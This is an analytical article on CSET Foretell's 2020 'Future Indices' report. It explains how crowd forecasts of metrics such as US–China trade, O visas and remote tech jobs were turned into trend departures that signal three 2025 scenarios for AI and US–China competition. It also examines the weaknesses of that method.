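# CSET Foretell's Future Indices: linking crowd forecasts of indicators to scenarios for AI and US–China competition

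## Why big policy questions are hard to forecast

In October 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), a short report on how to tell which of several possible futures is approaching. It proposed breaking each future into trends, finding measurable quantities that stand in for the trends, and asking a large group of people to forecast those quantities. If the group expected a clear break from the past, analysts would have an early sign of where events were heading. The worked example used three scenarios for 2025, which differed in how tense US–China relations had become and how well the American AI industry was doing.

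*Future Indices* treats AI as an industry that earns revenue, advertises jobs, hires foreign engineers and does research for the Department of Defense. It does not forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Forecasting researchers had known for several years that groups of ordinary people could forecast some world events surprisingly well, but seldom the ones policymakers most wanted to know about. Page and colleagues were responding to this problem.

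### Crowd forecasting and the ACE tournament

Crowd forecasting means collecting numerical forecasts from many people on precisely worded questions and combining them into one, most simply by taking the average. Averaging cancels many of the errors peculiar to each person. Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose ideas the CSET report builds on, thought organisations neglected even this easy step, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016).

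More elaborate methods give extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. They may also push the combined figure away from 50 percent, which Tetlock calls extremizing. If a hundred people each put the chance of an event near 70 percent for different reasons, each has only part of the evidence, and someone who had all of it would probably be more confident than 70 percent. The adjustment converts the probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a number *a* greater than one, and converts the result back to a probability. If *a* is 2, for instance, 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. In Tetlock's Nomura slides, *How much better can we get*, *a* rises with the diversity of the crowd. People who have already heard one another's arguments have less separate evidence to combine, so their average needs less adjustment.

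The best-known trial of these methods is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions covered events one month to one year ahead, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

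The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, reported that its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. These forecasts beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60 percent. Training against common biases improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. Statistical methods of combining forecasts added a further 35 percent over a simple average. Each year the project also put its top 2 percent of forecasters in their own teams. These "superforecasters" did not slip back toward the average the following year, as they would have if luck explained their scores.

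The 86.2 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the status quo usually holds. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar for the website Edge, that it had held on about 70 percent of questions in the tournament's last year, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have done tolerably well. The often-repeated claim that the project beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30 percent is also hard to check, because the public source Tetlock gave for it was a *Washington Post* column that drew on classified sources. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because the project assigned people to its conditions at random.

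None of this evidence concerns events very far in the future. In a later session of the same seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead, and that ACE had not asked about anything much further ahead. In earlier tournaments, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance on questions about events five years away, and the few who did were no better than a simple extrapolation of past data. The comparison with extrapolation matters for *Future Indices* because its method is useful only if the crowd knows something that extrapolation misses.

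### What a precise question leaves out

A tournament question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) gives the example that "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, whereas "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

Many questions in international politics are specific enough that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking for clarification. In October 2020, the crowd on Foretell, CSET's crowd forecasting platform for technology and security policy, put the chance of violent conflict in the South China Sea during the first half of 2021 at 17 percent. Page and Barker (2020) pointed out in *Forecasting Conflict in the South China Sea* that this is roughly one chance in a thousand per day. A naval planner can use such a number. An official deciding on a long-term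 policy toward China needs to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and to answer that, the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a threat and whose interests are at stake.

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) wrote in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions." Page and colleagues took this problem as their starting point. Tetlock elsewhere calls it a trade-off between rigor and relevance. For example, a question about Spanish bond yields is rigorous, but the answer reveals little about whether the eurozone will survive.

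Page and colleagues distinguish a problem of prediction from a problem of measurement. Prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, and the futures that interest policymakers are years away. Measurement is hard because "tensions" or "a strong tech sector" cannot be measured directly. A question can pose one problem without the other. The value of US–China trade ten years from now will be easy to measure but is very hard to forecast. Judging whether tensions are worse today than a year ago requires no forecast, but well-informed people may still disagree because one is thinking of tariffs and another of fighter jets. Better forecasters would help with prediction but would not resolve this kind of disagreement.

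### Question clusters

Tetlock's answer to both problems is the question cluster, a set of short-term, checkable questions that together bear on a question too big to ask directly. At the 2015 seminar, Tetlock used the example "Will China become more aggressive?" The cluster might include questions about whether China will try to block US naval forces in part of the Western Pacific, whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash around disputed islands, whether China will move against the Philippines at a contested reef, and how its defence spending will change. Several answers in the same direction should shift opinion, even though any one of them could have a local explanation.

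How far an observer should shift their belief in the pessimistic view of China depends on likelihood ratios. For each question, someone estimates how probable a given answer would be if that view were right and how probable if it were wrong, and the ratio compares the two. Suppose an observer starts with even odds, and each of three events is one and a half times as likely if the pessimistic view is right. If all three occur, and they are independent of one another whether or not the view is right, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77 percent. But three incidents that grow out of one fishing dispute are closer to a single piece of evidence, and multiplying their ratios would count it three times. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore recommends that the questions in a cluster correlate strongly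 with the outcome and weakly with each other.

At the seminar, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event might be a brief response to particular circumstances, and that a string of them might never add up to an aggressive decision on something large. Tetlock granted that the cluster "doesn't necessarily mean anything of the sort" and replied that it only shifts the probabilities one way or the other. That seems right, but the shift depends on likelihood ratios, which are themselves matters of opinion. Tetlock's preferred remedy was to have the rival camps in a debate nominate the questions and declare beforehand how much a wrong answer would change their minds. As of 2015, according to Tetlock, nobody had tried clusters on a large scale.

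The following year, in the conversation with Open Philanthropy, Tetlock applied the idea to AI. He suggested looking for signs that AI was advancing fast enough to disrupt labour markets, such as new feats like those of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, or driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member who was present, passed on a wider appeal for ideas titled *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*, "strong AI" being a loose term for machines with humanlike general abilities. The Nomura slides show a cluster of such signposts for the question of whether AI was driving a fourth industrial revolution. They included AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, the automation of half of accounting jobs by 2020, and a robotics industry worth more than $155 billion that same year.

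It is unclear how much any of these should count. A computer's victory at Go might be nearly as likely in a world where accountants keep their jobs as in one where they lose them. When Karger and colleagues returned to an AI cluster that experts had put together in 2015, they admitted that they had no objective way to check whether the experts had picked good signs. Later research studied how to choose the questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about the risks of AI. CSET had no such procedure to draw on in 2020.

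Scoblic and Tetlock's article joined question clusters to scenario planning, an older practice with a different purpose. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios of nuclear war because strategists had no past nuclear wars to learn from. Business planners later standardized the practice. They pick two major uncertainties and describe the four worlds produced by combining the extremes of each. The aim is to loosen assumptions, and scenario planners generally refuse to attach probabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock thought this gave decision-makers too little guidance. They cite a RAND study that described four possible Chinas in 2050 ("triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" and "imploding"), a range so wide that almost any policy would suit one of them.

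They proposed attaching a cluster of questions to each scenario. For a scenario in which China triumphs, the questions might include whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, by the end of 2020, and whether Chinese economic growth would exceed 10 percent in 2023. Intelligence agencies had long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, but forecasts have the advantage that they can change before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise the chance of a Chinese seizure of Itu Aba from 10 to 20 percent, the navy learns something useful while Taiwan still holds the island. If the other forecasts in the cluster move the same way, strategists have reason to reconsider their broader assessment.

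The article came out four months after Foretell opened and days before *Future Indices*, so CSET's design cannot have come from it. Page and colleagues cite it as a similar proposal and trace their own method to a paper on question clusters that Tetlock wrote for IARPA in 2017.

### Foretell in 2020

CSET launched Foretell as a pilot project in June 2020, on software built and maintained by the forecasting company Cultivate Labs. A programme called INFER replaced it in January 2022. By the time of the report, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. In mid-November 2020, Pineda's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (2020) counted just over 500 people with accuracy scores, based on only 20 questions. Tetlock estimated that the forecasts of some 300 ordinary good forecasters, properly combined, come close to those of ten superforecasters,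 which is mildly encouraging for a crowd of this size. But the Good Judgment Project had tuned its methods of combining forecasts on large amounts of earlier data, and Foretell had little data to use for this. Page and colleagues called the project a proof of concept and planned to compare the crowd with subject-matter experts during the rest of the pilot.

The launch post, CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), set out three terms on which the whole method depends:

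- A **scenario** is a description of what some part of the world might look like three to seven years ahead, for example a new Cold War between the United States and China.
- A **predictor** is a trend, stated in plain language, that would signal movement toward a scenario. Increasing US–China tensions would be a predictor of the new Cold War.
- A **metric** is a measurable quantity that stands in for a predictor and that people can forecast over the next three to 18 months, such as the total value of US–China imports and exports by the end of 2020.

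Every forecast question on Foretell was a metric. CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor because no single one captures it fully. Trade figures, for example, don't measure military incidents, or vice versa.

The crowd forecasts at most 18 months ahead, while the nearest scenario is three years away. Breaking the scenario into metrics produces questions short-term enough for the crowd to forecast, but somebody still has to infer the later years from the earlier ones. Tetlock recognised this problem in 2015 and thought early-warning questions would need updating from year to year.

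Foretell kept Tetlock's division of a big question into small ones but simplified how the answers are combined. Tetlock's clusters need an estimate, for every question, of how much likelier an answer is in one future than in another. Page and colleagues instead recorded only whether a predictor was evidence for a scenario, against it, or neither. They took the strength of the signal from trend departure, which measures how far the crowd's forecast lies from a statistical extension of past data. This made the system far easier to run, because data on trade and visas already exist and nobody has to estimate probabilities in hypothetical worlds. But it also means that the signal's strength reflects how surprising the forecast is. If the crowd expects a large break from the past that would be about equally likely in two of the scenarios, the size of the break will not help an analyst choose between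 them.

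## How the method turns forecasts into signals about scenarios

The method in *Future Indices* has five steps. An analyst breaks a scenario into predictors, finds metrics for each predictor, collects past data and crowd forecasts for each metric, measures how far the forecasts depart from the past trend, and combines these departures to judge which scenario is getting closer. Page and colleagues completed the first four steps and part of the fifth for their 2025 example.

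### Three scenarios from a two-by-two grid

The example starts from two uncertainties about 2025: whether US–China tensions will have risen or fallen, and whether the American AI industry will have boomed or declined. Combining them gives four possible worlds, three of which CSET developed into scenarios. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) had described these three scenarios at some length in June.

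In the Domestic & Securitized scenario, tensions have risen and the AI industry has declined. The world economy has not recovered from the downturn, the United States and China have almost completely separated their economies, and there have been conflicts in the South China Sea. Private money for startups and basic research has dried up. AI researchers depend more on defence funding and publish less freely, partly because defence grants restrict publication.

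In Virtually Integrated, by contrast, tensions have eased because both countries want to trade, and the AI industry is booming. Tech companies that began hiring remote workers during the pandemic have kept doing so and now draw on a global workforce. The pandemic also made people familiar with automation, and demand for it has brought in a wave of private investment.

In Tense Economic-Security Balance (Tense Balance), the industry has boomed despite rising tensions. Companies want foreign engineers and free trade, while the government worries about research security and supply chains. Balancing these interests has become the defining issue in American politics, and the Department of Defense and the tech companies are increasingly at odds.

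CSET left out the fourth scenario, in which tensions fall and the AI industry declines. In June, Aiken and Page reasoned that its most likely cause would be an "AI winter", a slump in the field itself, and that AI would then matter less to security policy. By October the reason had changed. After consulting experts, Page and colleagues had judged the combination unlikely. Because of this omission, Virtually Integrated is the only scenario in which tensions fall, so any sign of easing tensions counts in its favour, even if the AI industry is doing badly.

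### Predictors, metrics and forecasts

Aiken and Page listed seven or eight predictors for each scenario, but the table in *Future Indices* uses five. Page and colleagues calculated the trend departures below. The last three columns give the change that would point toward each scenario.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
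| US–China tensions | 0.6 | rise | fall | rise |
| Defense Department investment in AI research | 0.2 | rise | fall | rise |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | fall | rise | rise |
| Skilled-labour migration | −0.3 | fall | rise | not a predictor |
| Remote tech work | 5.2 | stable or fall | rise | not a predictor |

None of the five is unique to Tense Balance. In the October table, Tense Balance shares its first two predictors with Domestic & Securitized and its third with Virtually Integrated. The June list had included some that were unique to it, such as growing friction between the defence and tech sectors and a more contentious debate over open research, but CSET had no metric for several of these and was asking readers for suggestions.

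The next step is to find metrics. For US–China tensions, Page and colleagues used the value of goods trade, O visas granted to Chinese nationals, the percentage of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

The visa metric had to separate the effect of US–China tensions from that of the pandemic. O visas go to people of "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science and business, and to their families and support staff. Page (2020), in *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States*, reported that the number going to Chinese nationals fell from 1,758 in fiscal year 2019 to 688 in 2020. But the pandemic had halved the total number of O visas, so the raw count would have exaggerated the effect of tensions. CSET therefore asked about the Chinese share of the total, which fell from 5.5 to 4.3 percent.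 It did not adjust the trade metric in this way, although the pandemic had also reduced trade.

Other predictors have fewer metrics. Commercial investment has three (the revenue of the five biggest tech companies, fundraising by private tech companies, and job postings that require machine learning skills), and defence investment has two (AI contracts and AI grants). Skilled migration has one (H-1B work visas granted to big tech companies), as does remote tech work (the percentage of job postings for software engineers that allow it). The European Commission's guide to building indices of this kind, *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, recommends five to seven indicators for each dimension and accepts a minimum of three, which only tensions and commercial investment meet.

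In the third step, CSET gathers the past values of each metric, shows them to the forecasters, and asks for a forecast. On the question about trade in 2021, forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, from "less than $400 billion" to "more than $640 billion". CSET then reduced the crowd's distribution to a single number, which discards some useful information. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020), from an archive of Foretell's old questions, gives the crowd's odds when the question closed in March 2021. The crowd thought $480 billion to $560 billion was the most likely range, but gave a 37 percent chance that trade would exceed $560 billion, its level in 2019. Page and colleagues planned to use the full distributions later in the pilot.

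### Measuring the departure from trend

The fourth step compares the crowd's forecast with a historical projection, the value a statistical model gives when it extends past data forward. CSET used exponential smoothing. In its simplest form, the model keeps a running estimate of the level of a series and moves it part of the way toward each new observation, so recent values count more than old ones. CSET used the AAA ETS variant. The three letters describe the error, trend and seasonal pattern, according to OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, and A stands for "additive".

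The model also produces a 95 percent interval around its projection. If the series goes on behaving as it has in the past, the actual value should fall inside the interval 95 times out of 100. Trend departure is then:

trend departure = (forecast or actual value − historical projection) ÷ width of the 95 percent interval

Dividing by the interval puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on a common scale. It also accounts for each series' volatility, since a given gap is more surprising in a steady series than in a volatile one.

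Page and colleagues illustrate the formula with trade. In 2019, US–China goods trade came to $560 billion, which was $109 billion below the projection of about $669 billion. The interval was $71 billion wide, so the trend departure was 109 ÷ 71, or 1.5. For 2021 the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below a projection of $647 billion. By then the interval was $156 billion wide, and 142 ÷ 156 is 0.9. (The formula gives negative numbers in both cases. Page and colleagues call the metric "decreasing U.S.-China trade" and drop the minus sign, so that a positive number always means movement in the direction of the label.)

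The gap in dollars was 30 percent larger in 2021 than in 2019, yet the trend departure was about 40 percent smaller. The main reason is that the model's data now included the sudden drop in trade in 2019, which widened its range of projected outcomes. With the old interval of $71 billion, the 2021 forecast would have had a trend departure of 2.0.

Intervals also widen the further ahead they reach, and 2021 was two years beyond the last full year of data. By the formula in the textbook section *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models*, a model with a trend but no seasonal pattern has a forecast error variance of σ² one year ahead and σ²[1 + (α + β)²] two years ahead. σ² is the variance of the model's errors on past data, while α and β are the fractions of each new error that the model carries into its estimates of the level and the trend. The shock of 2019 raised σ², and the second year added the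 (α + β)² term. The extra year seems to have mattered little, since the interval CSET gave for 2020 when it later worked through that year's figures was $151 billion, almost as wide as the one for 2021, though its projection had changed slightly in the meantime.

This is awkward for a method that Page and colleagues hoped would serve as a warning system. After one shock, the next has to be larger to produce an equally strong signal. And if trade settled at a permanently lower level, the projection would gradually fall to that level, and the trend departure would shrink toward zero even if relations stayed just as bad.

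Trend departure can also be positive when the crowd doesn't expect a metric to get worse. The crowd's forecast for trade in 2021 was $14 billion higher than its forecast for 2020, a slight recovery, but the table records it as decreasing trade. The percentage of Americans with an unfavourable view of China stayed between 40 and 47 from 2005 to 2018 and then climbed to 73. At the end of October 2020, CSET (2020) reported that the crowd expected it to stay at about 73 through 2021. *Future Indices* still lists this metric as "increasing unfavorable public view on China", with a trend departure of 0.5. These entries mean only that the crowd expected worse values than the model did, but a reader could easily take them as forecasts of deterioration from 2020.

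The meaning of a departure of 0.5 depends on how the interval's width is measured. If the width runs from the lower bound to the upper bound, a value 0.5 widths from the projection lies at the edge of the interval, and anything beyond it should occur less than 5 percent of the time. Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT function* describes a function that instead returns the distance from the projection to one edge, which would put the edge at 1. Page and colleagues do not specify which measure they used. In its later analysis, CSET called departures below 0.3 "no trend departure", those from 0.3 to 1 "moderate" and those above 1 "large", and said it had chosen the boundaries arbitrarily.

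### Combining the metrics

The fifth step combines the results, starting with the metrics for each predictor. For US–China tensions, the four trend departures are 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for O visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace incursions. Their simple average is 0.625, which Page and colleagues round to 0.6.

An analyst who thought trade especially important and the incursions unimportant could weight the metrics differently. Page and colleagues give the example of 50 percent for trade, 10 percent for incursions and 20 percent for each of the others:

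0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.77, or about 0.8

For this predictor, none of the four numbers is negative, so the choice of weights affects the size of the signal but cannot turn it into a forecast of easing tensions.

The 1.1 for visas combines forecasts from two questions, one that assumed Donald Trump would win the 2020 election and one that assumed Joe Biden would. *Future Indices* does not explain how it merged them. According to Page, a week after the report came out, the crowd expected the Chinese share of O visas to fall to about 3.5 percent under Trump and to rise slightly, to 4.5 percent, under Biden.

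From these results, Page and colleagues preliminarily found that the two scenarios with high tensions, Domestic & Securitized and Tense Balance, were the most likely and were close in likelihood. The crowd expected both tensions and defence investment in AI to exceed their historical trends, which supported both of these scenarios and weighed against Virtually Integrated. Commercial investment is the only predictor in the table expected to move in opposite directions under the two most likely scenarios. The crowd's forecast for it was slightly above trend, which slightly favoured Tense Balance. Page and colleagues expected forthcoming questions on globalization and on friction between the Pentagon and industry to further distinguish the two scenarios.

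Future Indices does not mention remote tech work in explaining the finding, although that predictor points toward the Virtually Integrated scenario and its departure from trend, 5.2, is more than eight times that of any other predictor.

### What a score for each scenario would look like

Page and colleagues wrote that an analyst could, in principle, average the predictors as they had averaged the metrics, to measure how far the crowd thinks the world is heading toward each scenario. They chose not to because they thought that, with so few metrics and predictors, a second round of averaging would magnify any errors in the choice and weighting of indicators "without adding offsetting insight". Others have since taken this step. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, now publishes indexes that answer a vague question with a number between −100 and 100, derived from forecasts on narrower questions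 (Hickman 2025, *Announcing Indexes*).

The scores that follow are a new calculation from CSET's table and do not appear in *Future Indices*. The simplest procedure is to take the trend departure of each predictor, reverse its sign where the scenario calls for the opposite change, and average the results. For Virtually Integrated this gives

(−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 5.2) ÷ 5 = 0.86

In Domestic & Securitized, every predictor changes in the opposite direction, so the scenario's score is −0.86. (This counts "stable or decreasing" remote work as decreasing.) Tense Balance has only three predictors, and its score is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

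Virtually Integrated, the scenario that Page and colleagues considered least likely, comes first, and one of the two they considered most likely comes last by a wide margin. This is entirely because of remote work, and Virtually Integrated drops to last place when it is excluded. The table below shows several other defensible ways of handling remote work.

| Treatment of remote work | Tense Balance | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated |
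|---|---|---|---|
| Included at 5.2 | 0.33 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| Included at 5.2, with all 11 metrics weighted equally | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Replaced by 1.7, CSET's later figure for summer 2020 | 0.33 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cut to 1.1, the next-highest metric | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Left out | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

Reducing an extreme value to the next-highest one is a standard treatment for outliers, and the European Commission's guide recommends considering it, but the analyst must still choose whether to take that value from the metrics or the predictors. The table uses the next-highest metric, the 1.1 for O visas. With the next-highest predictor, the 0.6 for tensions, Virtually Integrated returns to last place, at −0.06. Tense Balance scores highest in every version except the first, but the order of the other two scenarios depends on how much remote work counts. With five equally weighted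 predictors, Virtually Integrated moves from last to second when remote work's trend departure passes 0.9, and it overtakes Tense Balance at about 2.6.

These results support the decision not to publish scores. They are harder to reconcile with the preliminary finding, because ranking three scenarios requires weighing the predictors against one another, even if nobody writes the weights down. Page and colleagues pointed to the check marks in their table, which show whether the crowd expects a change that fits each scenario. By that count, Tense Balance matches on all three of its predictors, Domestic & Securitized on three of five, and Virtually Integrated on two of five. This agrees with their finding, but it treats a departure of 5.2 as no more important than one of 0.2, and so ignores the size of the departure, which the fourth step is meant to measure.

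There may have been good reasons to discount remote work, since lockdowns had forced people to work from home and the change might not last. Page (2020) reported in *Tech Jobs are Going Remote; UK Leads the Way* that 5.1 percent of advertisements for software engineers allowed remote work in the second quarter of 2020, up from 2.6 percent in the previous quarter. But lasting remote work defines the Virtually Integrated scenario and gives it its name, and an analyst who sets aside the strongest evidence for a scenario should explain why.

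### Do big changes survive technical choices?

Page and colleagues acknowledged that many of their choices were debatable, including the projection algorithm and how they standardized the departures. They published their data and model and invited others to improve on them. But they considered many of these choices incidental because the method looks only for big changes, which "should not be sensitive to debatable technical choices."

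This is plausible as a claim about which changes an analyst will notice. Remote job postings had nearly doubled in a single quarter, and almost any method would have flagged them. It is much less convincing as a claim about the size of a departure, which is calculated by dividing by the interval. When a series has been very steady, the interval is small, so a modest difference in how the analyst estimates it can change the result a great deal. The largest departures will therefore often be the most sensitive to technical choices. For example, if a forecast lies six percentage points above the projection, an interval two points wide gives a departure of 3, and an interval one point wide gives 6.

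The remote-work figure, which comes from a question about January to March 2021, seems to be a case of this. For the same metric in July to September 2020, CSET later calculated that the crowd had forecast a departure of 1.7. If the projection and the interval were the same for both periods, the crowd's forecast for early 2021 would have to be about three times as far above the projection as its forecast for the previous summer. That is possible, but at least part of the difference probably comes from how CSET calculated the projection or the interval.

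A known error in the question does not explain it. CSET later voided the question because its graph showed remote work at 11.6 percent of postings in the third quarter of 2020, when the true figure was 8.4 percent. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings between January 1 and March* (2020) dates the faulty figure to 20 October. *Future Indices* was due out the day before, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), so the 5.2 must come from earlier forecasts.

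## Whether the indicators can tell the scenarios apart

CSET's metrics can help an analyst tell which scenario is approaching only if the crowd can foresee breaks from trend, the metrics measure the predictors they stand for, and the predictors differ between scenarios. Even a perfect forecast of trade would not help if trade does not track tensions, or if tensions rise in every scenario that is still plausible.

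### The test on 16 metrics

In March 2021 CSET tested the crowd's forecasts on the 16 Foretell metrics whose results were in. The crowd's error on each metric was the gap between the trend departure it had forecast and the one that occurred. The historical projection always forecasts a departure of zero, so its error is the size of the actual departure. The crowd's mean error was 0.28, and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was more accurate than the projection on nine questions and less accurate on two, and CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

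Twelve of the metrics departed from trend by at least 0.3, the point at which CSET began to call a departure moderate:

| Metric | Crowd's forecast | Actual departure |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| O-1 visas to Chinese nationals | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| News articles on privacy and security | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Unfavourable American views of China | 0.4 | 0.6 |
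| US–China trade | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Defense Department AI contracts | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Negative coverage of facial recognition | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Funding for private tech companies | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Defense Department AI grants | 0.0 | −0.3 |

These results are encouraging for a warning system. The crowd forecast a departure from trend of at least 0.3 in the first eight rows and got the direction right every time. It missed the departures in the last four rows, and it raised no false alarms about the four metrics that stayed near trend. CSET drew attention to the misses on facial recognition, where the crowd expected funding and controversy to stay on trend and both declined. The scoring counts these as ties because the projection was off by nearly the same amount.

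The sample is very small, though, as CSET acknowledged. A sign test leaves out the ties and treats each remaining question as a coin toss between the crowd and the projection. If the two were equally accurate, a split of nine to two or more lopsided, in either direction, would occur by luck about 6.5 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.065), just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

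A second copy of the post, CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*, has less favourable results, with a mean error of 0.34 against 0.56 (0.55 further down the page) and eight wins, three losses and five ties. The same sign test then gives p ≈ 0.23. At least part of the difference concerns defence spending on AI. In this copy, the crowd wrongly expected both contracts and grants to be well above the projection, whereas in the table above contracts did exceed it. CSET did not explain the discrepancy.

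Even 6.5 percent is too low, because the sign test assumes that the questions are independent. The pandemic affected remote work, visas, trade and probably fundraising within the same few months, so a forecaster who understood it well could have won several questions for the same reason.

The pandemic also gave the crowd an easy advantage. Forecasters in the summer of 2020 had read about the lockdowns, while the model had only the past values of each series. Some questions stayed open during the period they covered. CSET checked earlier forecasts for the questions where this seemed most worrying and found no material difference. But remote work had already jumped in the second quarter, so forecasters largely just had to expect the increase to last through the third. That metric accounted for about a third of the crowd's total advantage. Without it, the crowd still did better, with a mean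 error of roughly 0.29 against the model's 0.47.

The projection was also sometimes a weak benchmark. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion and the crowd forecast was $510 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, the same as in 2019, so the previous year's figure would have been a more accurate forecast than either.

The crowd did much worse on 2021 trade, the metric used in *Future Indices*, whose outcome came too late for CSET's test. The crowd forecast $505 billion, while the model projected $647 billion. The actual total was $657.4 billion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners*. The model missed by about $10 billion and the crowd by about $152 billion, or 0.98 of the interval's width. Replacing the forecast with the actual figure lowers the trend departure for US–China tensions from 0.6 to 0.4.

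On this evidence, the crowd could probably tell when a known shock had made the past a poor guide to the future. But the 16 metrics hardly test whether it can predict a shock.

### What the proxies measured

Trade with China was an ambiguous sign of tensions even before anyone tried to forecast it. The pandemic disrupted trade but did not simply lower this metric. In 2020, according to the US International Trade Commission, China regained its place as America's top trading partner, after falling behind Mexico and Canada the year before. In 2021, trade with China grew by 17 percent while American opinion of China remained very hostile. An analyst relying on trade would have concluded that relations were improving.

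CSET tried to remove the pandemic's effect on O visas by using the Chinese share of the total. This works only if the pandemic reduced visas in the same proportion everywhere, but travel bans and consulate closures began and ended at different times in different countries. The Chinese share fell about twice as far below trend as the crowd had forecast. The drop could reflect worse relations, longer closures or both, and the metric cannot separate these causes.

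The opinion metric has a different problem, which is that its survey method changed. The Pew Research Center, whose surveys CSET used, polled Americans by telephone until the summer of 2020 and then switched to an online panel. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) gives both series. In the spring of 2020, 66 percent of telephone respondents had an unfavourable view of China, compared with 79 percent of the panel. Joining the last telephone figure, 73 percent, to the panel's 77 percent in 2021 makes unfavourable views appear to have risen, but within the panel they fell by two points between 2020 and 2021.

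*Future Indices* measures "Chinese incursions of Japanese air space" by counting how often Japan scrambled fighters against Chinese aircraft. Most scrambles respond to aircraft that approach Japan's airspace but never enter it, and Japan decides when to send a jet. In March 2021, The Japan Times (2021) reported, citing government sources, that Japan had begun scrambling only against Chinese aircraft that threatened to violate its airspace, and that the count had dropped sharply despite China's continued activity. In April, the newspaper reported 458 scrambles for the full fiscal year, down from 675. Japan's Ministry of Defense denied changing its policy and told Stars and Stripes that "nothing has changed." Either way, an analyst cannot attribute the drop to Chinese restraint without knowing Japan's rules for scrambling.

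CSET tried to compensate for flawed metrics by using several of them. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety praised *Future Indices* and agreed that a few overlapping proxies capture a vague concept better than any single imperfect question. But using several proxies costs more, forecasters can find a bundle of similar questions dull, and some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many proxies one adds.

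Averaging helps most when the proxies' errors have separate causes. The change in Pew's survey method and the reported change in Japan's scramble policy caused errors of this kind, which more metrics would dilute. But the pandemic affected several metrics at once, so adding more trade and travel figures to the index would have made its results look firmer without making them more accurate.

### Diagnostic value

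Even if all the metrics were sound, they would help an analyst choose between two scenarios only if they had diagnostic value, which is how far an observation shifts the odds between the two. As in a question cluster, this depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the observation's probability in one scenario divided by its probability in the other.

CSET published no such probabilities, so the numbers below are invented. The three scenarios are assumed to be equally likely at the start, and tensions and investment are assumed to move independently within each scenario.

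| Invented example | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that tensions rise | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that commercial AI investment rises | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After tensions rise | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| After investment rises too | 17% | 15% | 68% |

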